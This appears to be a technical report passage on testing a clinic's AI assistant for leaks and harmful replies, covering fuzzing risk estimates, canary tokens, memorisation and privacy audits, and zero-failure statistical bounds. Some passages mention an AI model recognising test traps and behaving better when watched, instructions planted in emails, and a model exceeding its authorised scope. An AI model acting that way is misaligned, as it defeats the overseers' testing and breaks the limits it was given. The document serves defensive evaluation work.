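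Even a full grid leaves much untested. A cell counts as covered after one suitable user message in a conversation aimed at the right principle. If the assistant states a dose in 1% of its replies to such messages, a single message will miss this 99% of the time. A campaign has 1,920 user messages, an average of 30 per cell, and even 30 independent replies would contain no dose about 74% of the time.

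The grid also leaves out the order of events. With 16 combinations possible at each turn, an eight-turn conversation can follow 16⁸ sequences, or about 4.3 billion. A patient who first discusses a doctor's letter and then asks "so, two of them?" may get a different answer from one who asks that at the start.

Each cell is also broad. The clinic's cell for friendly questions about tablets, for example, would include every drug and every language. Ghate and colleagues point out that their grid has no dimension for emotion or mounting pressure, that all their conversations were in English, and that eight turns may be too few to reveal failures that develop slowly.

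### Estimating what a clean campaign missed

Coverage measures progress through a known list, but not how much lies outside it. Ecologists have a similar problem when they collect insects in a rain forest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to software testing, treating each test input as a captured insect and the program's behaviour on that input as the insect's species.

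Suppose that n inputs have produced no violation. Three quantities describe the next input:

- r is the residual risk, the probability that the input reveals a violation.
- m is the discovery probability, the probability that it shows anything new, harmful or not.
- U is the expected number of new items it shows, such as branches that no earlier input reached.

They satisfy

r ≤ m ≤ U.

If no violation has occurred so far, any violation would be something new, so r cannot exceed m. Each input that shows something new adds at least one item to the count, so m cannot exceed U. For example, if one input in 1,000 shows something new, and such inputs show 20 new branches on average, then m is 0.1% and U is 0.02. If one in 50 of the inputs that show something new is a violation, r is 0.002%.

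The first inequality holds only if every violation counts as a new item. A crash might occur on a path through the program that earlier inputs had taken safely, but Böhme still counts it as new by treating it as a separate species.

The standard estimate of U comes from the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If f₁ items have appeared exactly once in n inputs, the Good–Turing estimate is

f₁ / n.

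To see why, suppose each input shows exactly one item. An input that came last would have shown something new only if no other input showed the same item. This is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs, so f₁ / n is the share of inputs that would have shown something new in last place. The argument assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so it fails if the fuzzer's later inputs differ systematically from its earlier ones.

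The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the estimate on a simplified version of Turing's problem. In 2,000 simulated wartime messages, 802 three-letter keys appeared exactly once, so the estimate was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

Now suppose the clinic's engineers run 10,000 independent conversations, sort each one into a kind of behaviour, and find that 12 kinds occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next conversation shows a new kind is

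12 / 10,000 = 0.12%.

At 10,000 sessions a day, staff should expect about 12 that are unlike any they saw in testing. This rate is a weak limit on violations, since it is about 360 times the rate the clinic tolerates for doses. Finding no violations in the same 10,000 random trials gives a tighter limit of about 0.03%, as a later section explains. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether further testing is likely to reveal anything new.

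Böhme used it this way on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. The fuzzer AFL ran for a week without causing a crash. The table shows the campaign after 12 and 24 hours.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |

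A related formula estimates the total number of paths the fuzzer could ever find. If S paths have appeared so far, and f₂ of them appeared exactly twice, the estimate is S + f₁² / (2f₂). After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, giving an estimate of about 6,370. After a week and 973 million inputs, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The early estimate was therefore probably about 18% too high, though AFL did find 448 more paths after the first 12 hours.

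These estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the clinic's fuzzer never attaches a file, a discovery probability of one in a million does not apply to emails with attachments.

### When feedback makes the estimate too low

AFL is a greybox fuzzer, so its inputs are not interchangeable. In 2018 Böhme judged that the estimates performed reasonably well anyway, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that should run orders of magnitude longer.

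They call the cause adaptive bias. Each time a greybox fuzzer adds a seed, it becomes more likely to reach the code beyond that seed. The probability of finding a particular error can therefore rise during the campaign, while the estimate still includes the early inputs that had little chance of finding it.

Suppose a fuzzer runs a million inputs that all fail a login check. The next input passes and becomes a seed. The fuzzer now uses this seed half the time, and one in 100 of its mutations reaches new code. The discovery probability is therefore at least one in 200. If the successful login is the only item that has appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is about one in a million, which is at least 5,000 times too low.

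Correcting for this is difficult. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested two existing corrections on eight programs. One counts only the items seen once since the fuzzer last added a seed. Its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program, and typically by about 2,600. The other makes a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by how often the fuzzer picks that seed. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, which is safer than underestimating but may lead engineers to test for much longer than necessary.

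The clinic's engineers can avoid the problem by using feedback to find violations, then switching it off and running a fresh random sample to estimate the remaining risk. They could not apply the Good–Turing estimate to conversations from a RoleFUZZER campaign, because the planner chooses later conversations based on earlier results.

### When dependence makes the estimate too high

Even without feedback, the estimate can be far too high if one input reveals many new items at once. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program in which most inputs follow a path of 20 to 30 steps. The hundredth input is the first to enter a rarely used part of the program, where paths have about 1,000 steps. The number of items seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which raises the Good–Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

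The items in a long path are not independent, because an input that reaches the first step usually reaches many of the others. Lee and Böhme therefore count inputs instead of items. Their estimate of the discovery probability is

(number of inputs that contain at least one item seen nowhere else) / n.

In the example, three of the 100 inputs contain such an item, so the estimate is 0.03. The formula comes from statisticians who studied classical Chinese poetry, where several rare characters may occur in one line. Lee and Böhme developed a way to compute the estimate without storing a record of every input, which makes it practical for campaigns with millions of runs.

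The clinic's figure of 0.12% could have the same fault if a conversation can show several kinds of behaviour. If all 12 kinds seen only once came from three long conversations about unusual illnesses, the better estimate would be 3 / 10,000, or 0.03%.

Lee and Böhme compared the two estimates by fuzzing the eight programs for 24 hours without feedback, 20 times each. The median error of their estimate was about a fifth of the Good–Turing error. For the database program SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after an average of 6.4 minutes. Their estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and the Good–Turing estimate after almost six hours. On libpng, another image library, the two estimates were about equally accurate, because its inputs rarely showed many new items at once.

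Both estimates are far higher than the residual risk. In four programs with known bugs, the Good–Turing estimate was about 120 to 3,600 times the true probability of finding a new bug. Lee and Böhme's estimate was about 40 to 350 times that probability, because most new behaviour is harmless.

If no item has appeared exactly once, both formulas give zero, although something may still be undiscovered. Lee and Böhme replace the zero count with one. The estimate from 10,000 conversations then cannot fall below one in 10,000, and the clinic would need at least 3.65 million conversations to reach the rate it tolerates for leaked records.

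For the timing leak described earlier, engineers need to know how much response times can differ. Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, fuzz pairs of runs that differ only in a secret, and use the largest differences so far to predict future ones. They tested the method on a password checker, counting executed instructions instead of measuring time. After 3,226 inputs, they predicted a maximum difference of 73 instructions over the next 20,000 inputs, with an interval from 48 to 99, and observed 96. But they underestimated the leak over the next 1,000 inputs, predicting a maximum between 36 and 50 and observing 84.

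### Sampling users instead of machine inputs

A fuzzer's discovery probability depends on how it generates inputs, which may bear little resemblance to what patients do. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) instead applies the Good–Turing formula to test users, counting each encounter between a user and a defect as one draw. If n encounters include s defects that occurred exactly once, s / n estimates the probability that the next encounter involves a defect nobody has seen.

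They describe this as a conservative upper bound, and on average it is. If defect i accounts for a share pᵢ of encounters, the average estimate is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The average true probability of meeting an unseen defect is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Each term in the second sum is the matching term in the first multiplied by 1 − pᵢ, which is below 1, so the second sum is smaller.

An estimate that is too high on average can still be too low much of the time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated software with 20 equally common defects and obtained the following results.

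| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true probability | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 encounters, the supposed upper bound was below the true value in 47% of samples, whereas a 95% confidence bound would be below it at most 5% of the time.

The 89% in the last row comes almost entirely from samples in which all 20 defects had already appeared. The true probability of encountering a new defect was then zero, so no estimate could be too low. In the other samples, the estimate was almost always too low. At least one defect was missing from each of these samples, and every defect accounts for 5% of encounters, so the true probability was at least 5%. The estimate would have been that high only if at least five defects had appeared exactly once, and the average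 number was about 0.6.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and point to general inequalities that can provide a safety margin. A clinic that uses the method should add this margin.

The method also needs a record of every encounter. An ordinary list of bug reports isn't enough, because people tend to report a problem once, however many users have encountered it. Most defects on such a list would appear to have occurred only once, so the estimate would be close to 100%. The clinic could log faults automatically, but the log would include only those its software can detect.

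The draws must also be interchangeable. Twenty sessions with one anxious patient provide less information than one session with each of 20 patients. The formula gives a spelling mistake the same weight as a leaked record, so the clinic would have to analyse serious faults separately.

### Behaviours without a fixed list

A program's code determines its branches, so two engineers who use the same recording tool will count the same branches. Conversations have no comparable definition of a "kind of behaviour", so someone has to decide where one kind ends and another begins, and the estimate depends on that decision.

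The estimate depends on how finely the engineers classify their 10,000 conversations. If they sort them into 30 broad topics, every topic will probably occur many times, making both f₁ and the estimate zero. If they treat each exact wording as a separate kind, nearly all the conversations will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. The figure of 0.12% comes from a classification between these extremes, and a slightly different one might have given 0.02% or 2%. The engineers should at least fix the classification before they run the conversations, so that they cannot adjust it until the result is acceptable.

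Broad kinds can also break the inequality r ≤ m. Suppose one kind is "answers a question about a painkiller", and the engineers have already seen it hundreds of times. A reply that answers such a question and adds a dose would not count as new, so the discovery probability could be lower than the probability of a violation. The engineers can restore the inequality by making "states a dose" a separate kind, as Böhme did for crashes. But they then rely on the detector to identify conversations of that kind, and a dose it misses will count as familiar behaviour.

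A finite program has a limited number of branches, but patients may keep producing new kinds of conversation because they mention new medicines and use new slang. An estimate of the remaining risk made in March may therefore be out of date by June, even if the model has not changed.

Extremely rare behaviours cause a further difficulty because Böhme's approach assumes that rare items already seen carry most of the information about items not yet seen. It is easy to write a program that contradicts this, with one branch that almost no input reaches. Böhme replies that typical programs are not like this, and cites experiments on real software. Those experiments did not involve language models, in which one odd phrase may trigger a reply unlike any other. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof that no method can consistently estimate the unseen probability without assumptions about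 how common the rarest kinds are.

Because the estimate is an average, it gives little assurance against someone looking for a rare trigger. As Böhme explains, it is the chance that an attacker succeeds with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no better than the tester's. Passing a fixed set of attacks puts no bound on what an adaptive attacker can find by revising each attempt after seeing the last reply.

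## Testing for leaks with canary tokens

Canary tokens, or canaries for short, make leaks easier to detect because engineers choose the secret themselves. For example, if they invent a patient with a reference number that no real patient has, a simple text search is enough to find that number in outgoing email. The name refers to the birds that miners once carried to warn them of gas.

Testers put canaries in a running system to detect leaks, and in training data to help measure how much a model has memorised. The clinic needs to test for memorisation only if somebody trains the model on its patients' records.

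### Planting canaries in the clinic's system

The idea is older than language models. Symantec (2003) described how a hospital could add a medical record for an invented patient called "John F. Kennedy" to its database. Nobody would have a proper reason to open the record, so anyone who did would probably be looking through records they shouldn't. Symantec called such bait a honeytoken, a name security engineers still use.

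The clinic should plant a different canary everywhere data might leak from, so that an alert also shows where the data came from.

| Place | Canary | What an alarm shows |
|---|---|---|
| Patient database | Invented patients, each with a unique reference number, phone number and email address | Records have left the database |
| The assistant's standing instructions | A random code | The assistant has revealed its instructions |
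| Each staff mailbox | A message with a false password, different in every mailbox | Somebody has read that mailbox and tried the password |
| Settings files for the report scripts | A login for a decoy system | Somebody, or some program, has read the file and used the login |
| Text that the model receives in a session | An invented patient number that changes every session | Text from that session has escaped |

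The canary in the session text shows whether a leak came through the model or from a theft of the database. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) does something similar with passwords. The real credentials stay in the software that runs the tools, so the tools keep working, and the model's context contains only false ones. A false credential in a reply shows that the leak came through the model.

The number of canaries depends on the size of leak that the clinic wants to detect. If a thief copies a random share p of all records, the chance that the copy includes at least one of k canaries is

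1 − (1 − p)^k.

To have a 95% chance of detecting the theft of 1% of the records, the clinic needs about 300 invented patients. But if the clinic has 50,000 real patients and the assistant sends one randomly chosen record to the wrong address, the chance that it is a canary is only about 0.6%. For tests before release, the engineers should therefore use a copy of the system in which every patient is invented, so that any leaked record sets off an alarm.

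Each canary must be unlikely to appear by chance. Suppose the clinic's outgoing messages contain a million random 16-digit numbers a year, and there are 300 canaries of the same length. The chance of any match is about 3 in 100 million. With seven digits, matches with invoice or phone numbers would be common. The software would then have to look for the number together with the invented surname. Every field should be unique to one canary, because a leak may include only the phone number. If the invented patients' email addresses belong to the clinic, a message to one of them also reveals a leak that the clinic's own monitoring missed.

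The monitoring software has to search every route out of the system: emails, replies to patients, web requests, script arguments and error logs. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* excludes credentials that an agent passes in tool-call arguments. The clinic can't make this exception, because its assistant sends email through a tool call. Engineers should also send a few canaries out along each route to measure the detector's sensitivity.

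Some canary files contact their owner when somebody opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that AI services typically strip out the active content that sends this alert. The paper's method hides marks in the text instead, for example by replacing some letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. If the clinic's software converts look-alike characters to a standard form, as constrained decoding requires, it will erase these marks.

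An alarm shows which canary token leaked and by what route, but not why. An outsider may have planted instructions in an email, the model may have made a mistake, or a receptionist may have forwarded the wrong file. Symantec similarly notes that an employee may have opened a honeytoken out of confusion. The staff have to read the session's log to find the cause.

### Exposure

A model trained on a secret may reveal it long afterwards. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence containing a US social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the combined text. When they supplied the sentence's opening words and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. They had stopped training when the model performed best on new text, so overtraining was not the cause.

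Asking a model to complete a secret detects only strong memorisation. Carlini and colleagues therefore developed a more sensitive measure called exposure. They start with a template such as "The random number is", followed by nine digits. They pick one of the possible numbers at random and insert the completed sentence into the training data. After training, they rank all the possible numbers by the probability the model gives them.

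Let |R| be the number of candidates. Somebody who guesses without the model needs about |R| / 2 attempts on average. Somebody with access to the model can guess in order of probability, and the number of attempts then equals the canary's rank. The model therefore reduces the work by a factor of

(|R| / 2) / rank.

The base-2 logarithm of this factor is log₂|R| − log₂(rank) − 1. Carlini and colleagues drop the constant 1 for simplicity, which gives

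exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank).

For a nine-digit number, |R| is 10⁹ and log₂|R| is about 29.9. A canary that ranks first therefore has the maximum exposure of 29.9. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9, and at rank 500 million it is 1.

If the model has learned nothing about the canary, every rank is equally likely. The chance of an exposure of k or more is then about 2⁻ᵏ, so about one canary in 1,000 would reach an exposure of 10 by luck.

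In one experiment, the inserted number 281265017 ranked first out of a billion possible numbers. The model gave the sentence containing it a probability of about one in 25,000, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Yet the most probable first digit was 0, so always choosing the most probable next character would have produced a different number. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure but separately measures whether the model outputs the secret.

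Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, so testers usually compare the canary with a random sample. If the canary ranks above all 1,000 alternatives, they can conclude only that its exposure is probably around 10 or more. Carlini and colleagues estimate higher values by fitting a curve to the sample.

Their largest test was on Smart Compose, a Google tool that completes sentences in emails. Its model was trained on about a billion word sequences from users' messages. A canary inserted once had negligible exposure, and even one inserted 10,000 times reached only 10, far too low for their methods to extract it. A translation model with only 100,000 training pairs memorised much faster. One insertion made the canary about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four were enough for complete memorisation. If the clinic trains a model on a few thousand letters, the translation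 model is probably a better guide than Smart Compose to how much it will memorise.

### Differential privacy as an upper limit

Low exposure shows that the model did not strongly memorise those canaries, but it doesn't put a limit on what the model could have learned from other records. Differential privacy provides such a limit by requiring that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the result of training.

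Let M be the training procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ by one record. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the model at any step and then adds random noise.

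Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter model trained this way from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose an attacker tries to tell whether a sequence was in the training data, and wrongly says yes for 1% of sequences that were not. Since e² is about 7.4, the attacker can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of those that were. Google also gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google detected no memorisation, whereas all its earlier Gemma models had shown some.

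The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one fact. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies have an ε limit of 7 × 2 = 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, this limit rules out very little. A patient with a long illness may appear in dozens of letters, so the clinic would need a guarantee that covers each patient's whole file.

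Privacy also makes the model less useful. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google estimates that such private models are about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

### Canary audits as a lower limit

The proof behind an ε assumes that the code does what its designers intended. Auditors can test this assumption by planting canaries and trying to tell from the model whether each one was in the training data (membership inference).

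Let S be the set of trained models for which the attack answers "yes, this canary was in the data". If the canary was present, the probability of a yes is the attack's true-positive rate, TPR. If it was absent, the probability is the false-positive rate, FPR. The definition of differential privacy then gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

and rearranging it gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

A proof therefore gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the code contains an error. If the lower bound is much smaller, the true leakage may be anywhere between them.

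For example, suppose auditors train a small model 1,000 times, 500 times with one invented record in the data and 500 times without it. The attack answers yes for 150 of the models that trained on the record (30%) and for 5 of the others (1%). With δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives

ln((0.30 − 0.00001) / 0.01) ≈ 3.4.

But five false positives is a small number, and the auditors may have been lucky. With 97.5% confidence in each case, the true-positive rate is at least 26% and the false-positive rate is at most 2.3%. Together, these limits give a lower bound on ε of only about 2.4, with 95% confidence. This refutes a claim that ε is 2 but not a claim that it is 3, which the uncorrected figure would have seemed to refute.

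Confidence limits are needed because an attack with no false positives would otherwise imply that ε is infinite. When they are applied to these 1,000 models, even a perfect attack would support a lower bound of only about 4.9.

### Auditing with a single training run

Training a large language model 1,000 times is too expensive. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, avoid this by planting many canaries at once. They toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train the model once, and then guess the result of each toss. They may skip a guess when they are unsure.

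Before training, each canary is equally likely to be in or out. If δ is zero, the trained model can change these odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so the probability of a correct guess is at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

This probability is 73% for an ε of 1 and 98% for an ε of 4. The guesses are not independent, because they all depend on the same model. Steinke and colleagues prove that, if δ is zero, the attack is still no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently correct with this probability.

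Suppose an attack makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right. The one-sided 95% lower limit on its success probability is about 72%, which gives a lower bound on ε of ln(0.72 / 0.28), or about 0.9. Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 1.8 for an image classifier whose ε was proved to be at most 4. Their attack could use the model's state at every step of training.

A low result from such an audit is weak evidence that little has leaked. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that the one-run method generally gives a bound below the true ε, even for simple procedures with carefully chosen settings. The bound also depends on the choice of canary. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimised canaries for image models and, in some tests, obtained bounds several times higher than those in earlier work. *UniAud* (2025) reports that, for a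 proved ε of 4, the best earlier bounds were about 1.3 with access only to the final model and about 2.2 with access to the whole of training.

### Audits of language models

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have underestimated memorisation because they plant canaries made of random tokens, which models do not memorise especially well. Other researchers keep finding memorised text by searching for whatever is easiest to extract. Panda and colleagues tried several alternatives to random tokens, including new tokens added to the vocabulary and used only in canaries.

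At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 49.6% of the new-token canaries and 4.2% of the random canaries in an ordinary fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

They then audited GPT-2 small, an older model, after private fine-tuning with a proved ε of 4. They generated 1,000 canaries, inserted half of them and made 100 guesses about which ones they had inserted. Across four set-ups, the average lower bound on ε at 95% confidence was 0.97 with new tokens and 0.09 with random ones. An auditor who used only random canaries would have found almost no leakage from the same training procedure. Even the higher bound is far below the proved limit, since e^ε is about 2.6 for the audit and 55 for the proof. They trained the model on each canary about 100 times to get these results, and the audit found no leakage when they trained on each one about once.

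Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a larger and more recent model, Gemma 3 12B, and more realistic canaries. They had a language model write emails at a high temperature, which produces unusual text that still has some structure. They inserted 3,000 of these canaries into a collection of real emails from the energy company Enron, repeating each one between 1 and 30 times, and kept another 3,000 out for comparison.

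The best canary depended on the attack. Very unusual text made it easiest to tell whether a canary had been in the training data, while more natural text was easiest to reconstruct. Mitchell and colleagues tested reconstruction by giving the model 50 tokens and asking for the next ten. The clinic should test with both kinds of canary, because it wants to prevent attackers from reconstructing text and from learning whether somebody is a patient. To get clear results, Mitchell and colleagues used so many canaries that they replaced 6.4% of the training data when each was repeated ten times. They suggest that a production model might need fewer, to limit the effect on its performance.

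Canaries normally have to be added to the data before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using random strings already in the data, such as the long codes programmers use to identify versions of files. Anyone who knows how such a code is made can generate any number of new ones. If the model never trained on the real code, that code should be equally likely to take any rank among the new ones.

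They took 100 real codes from each part of a model's training data and compared each with 127 fresh ones. For four models with up to 12 billion parameters, the test identified every part that the model had trained on and raised no false alarms about other data. Evidence about any single code was much weaker. In data from GitHub, the best attack scored the real code higher than a fresh one about 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. In text from Stack Exchange, the success rate was close to chance.

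The clinic could use this method on a model already trained on its records if the patient numbers contain random digits. Sequential numbers would not work, because randomly generated alternatives would differ from them in ways unrelated to training. Rossi and colleagues found that even generating codes in the wrong letter case produced false positives.

### Why a silent canary can mislead

A secret may escape in another form without setting off the alarm. Soon after honeytokens got their name, a press report on the Information Security News mailing list pointed out that a thief could hide them by compressing and password-protecting the stolen data. A model may also change the wording. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found approximate copies of training text roughly 24 times as often as exact ones. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*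 (2022) showed that models can alter memorised text just enough to pass a check for exact matches.

The clinic's software should therefore unpack archives, decode common encodings and allow for small differences. The mail gateway should hold any attachment the software cannot read. Engineers can help a judge recognise paraphrases by giving an invented patient an unusual combination of details, such as a past career as a lighthouse keeper and a rare allergy.

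Another approach needs no definition of what a leak looks like. *ContextLeak* (2025) audits systems that place private examples in a model's prompt. A coin toss decides whether the prompt includes a canary, and an auditor guesses from the output whether it did. The clinic could run 1,000 sessions this way, with an invented record as the canary. If the auditor guesses correctly in 560 of them, the replies depend on the record in some way, because luck alone would produce a score that high less than once in 10,000 audits. A success rate near 50% shows only that this auditor found no difference.

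Real data may also appear more often than the canaries. A canary that the clinic inserts once provides little information about the risk of leaking a patient's address that appears in 200 letters. Engineers can count how often the most common real details appear and insert some canaries equally often. They can also remove duplicates from the training data, but an address in 200 different letters will remain.

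A canary that looks artificial can skew a test's results in either direction. *PHANTOM* (2026) criticises honeytokens that do not fit their organisation, because an intruder may notice and avoid them. Odd canaries in training data can be easy to detect in the model but rarely affect what it writes. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) studied synthetic text that an organisation generates with a model trained on private data and then releases. It found that a canary had to occur 8 to 16 times more often in the training data to be as detectable from the released text as from the model. It proposes canaries with a natural beginning, which makes the model more likely to produce related text, and an unusual ending, which makes the canary's influence easier to recognise.

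Mitchell and colleagues developed a more sensitive test for released text. They trained a second model on the text and checked whether that model gave the original canaries a higher probability than similar text that nobody had inserted. The test revealed leaks even though the attacker had no access to the original model. The clinic should run such a test before it publishes "artificial" patient letters.

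Filters can also be a problem if they remove canaries but not real secrets. A program that cleans the training data may delete random strings as rubbish, or an output filter may block the format of the invented patient numbers while letting real names through. Engineers should confirm that the canaries are still in the data after cleaning, and run some tests with the output filter off. They should also withhold part of the canary list from the people who build the filters. Natural identifiers are harder to filter out. Rossi and colleagues found tens of thousands of them in Dolma, a public training dataset that had already been extensively cleaned.

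Finally, a model may recognise the trap and behave better than it would with a real record. This is a form of evaluation awareness, which a later section covers. In the early days of honeytokens, the hacker Adrian Lamo told the press that he ran credit checks to find out whether stolen social security numbers were real. An agent with access to the clinic's database could similarly look for past appointments and prescriptions. Lance Spitzner, who promoted honeytokens, replied that such checks should not matter, because the alarm should sound as soon as anyone opens the false record. That works against a thief, but the clinic's assistant opens invented records as part of the test, so its engineers cannot rely on such an alarm. They can give each invented patient a plausible history and keep the list of canaries out of everything the model reads, but they cannot be sure that the model has not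 detected the trap.

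## What zero failures in random trials proves

When engineers find no violations in a set of random trials, they can put an upper limit on the violation rate, whatever the forbidden behaviour is. The calculation assumes that they drew the sessions at random from the population they care about, which the next section covers, and that the sessions' results are independent. It also assumes that the detector catches every violation. If it misses some, the engineers divide the limit by its sensitivity, as described earlier.

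### The zero-failure bound

If the violation rate is p, one session is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent sessions are all clean with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With a rate of 1%, 100 sessions would all be clean about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is no reason to rule out 1%. With a rate of 5%, it would happen only 0.6% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

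(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The last column of the table applies each bound to the 10,000 sessions a day that the clinic expects.

| Clean sessions | 95% upper bound | Expected violations a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
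| 100 | 2.95% | 108,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 10,900 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1,090 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 109 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 11 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 1.1 |

The 10,000 clean trials from the start of this report therefore don't rule out three violations a day, though they don't show that violations are this common.

A published zero means little without the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorised scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. If a zero like this came from 50 independent runs, the upper bound would be 5.8%. If it came from 1,000, the bound would be 0.3%. Either would be a large improvement on 48%, but a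 company that runs the model millions of times would need to know which bound applied.

### When the trials include a violation

The same reasoning works when the detector finds violations. For x violations in n trials, the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer violations would occur only 5% of the time. For one violation, the engineers solve

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

where the first term is the chance of no violations and the second is the chance of exactly one. Limits calculated this way are called Clopper–Pearson limits. They are exact in the sense that they never err more often than stated, though they often err less.

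A two-sided interval also has a lower limit, the rate at which x or more violations would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. The upper limit uses the other 2.5% of the 5% allowance for error, so it is higher than the one-sided limit, which uses the full 5%. The table gives both versions for 10,000 trials, as rates per 10,000.

| Violations found | One-sided 95% upper limit | Two-sided 95% interval |
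|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

With no violations, the two-sided limit is about 3.7 / n, compared with 3 / n for the one-sided limit. Two laboratories could therefore publish different limits from identical results. The one-sided limit suits the clinic, which only needs to know whether the rate is low enough. The engineers should choose which limit to use before they see the results and name it in their report.

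### How many sessions the clinic needs

The clinic tolerates a rate of one leak in 3,650,000 sessions, or about 2.7 in 10 million. To support that claim with no violations, it needs

2.996 × 3,650,000 ≈ 10.9 million

clean sessions, which equals three years of its planned traffic. The same ratio applies to any such target: showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once a year takes about three clean years' worth of use. For doses, where the clinic accepts one slip a month, it needs about 911,000 clean sessions. If the engineers can only be sure that the detector catches 75% of leaks, the 10.9 million becomes 14.6 million.

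A system whose failure rate is exactly the maximum the clinic tolerates passes this test 5% of the time, as intended. A system with half that rate is good enough to deploy but passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate of about 1/58 of the tolerated maximum.

The clinic can make the test fairer by allowing one violation and running more sessions, about 17.3 million in total. A system that commits violations at a tenth of the tolerated rate then passes 92% of the time. The engineers have to choose this design before the test starts.

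Small rates also look different once many people use a system. At one violation in a million uses, a million uses produce one violation on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%.

If a system commits one violation per million uses on average, the chance of seeing at least one violation in three million uses is about 95%. A clinic running 10,000 sessions a day would reach a million sessions in 100 days. A service with 100 million uses a day would average 100 violations a day.

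### Many samples from few prompts

It is easier to collect 300 realistic prompts and sample 100 replies to each than to collect 30,000 prompts. But replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so each further reply provides less information than a reply to a new prompt would. Even if all 30,000 replies are clean, they don't justify the upper bound of 1 in 10,000 that the rule of three gives for 30,000 independent replies.

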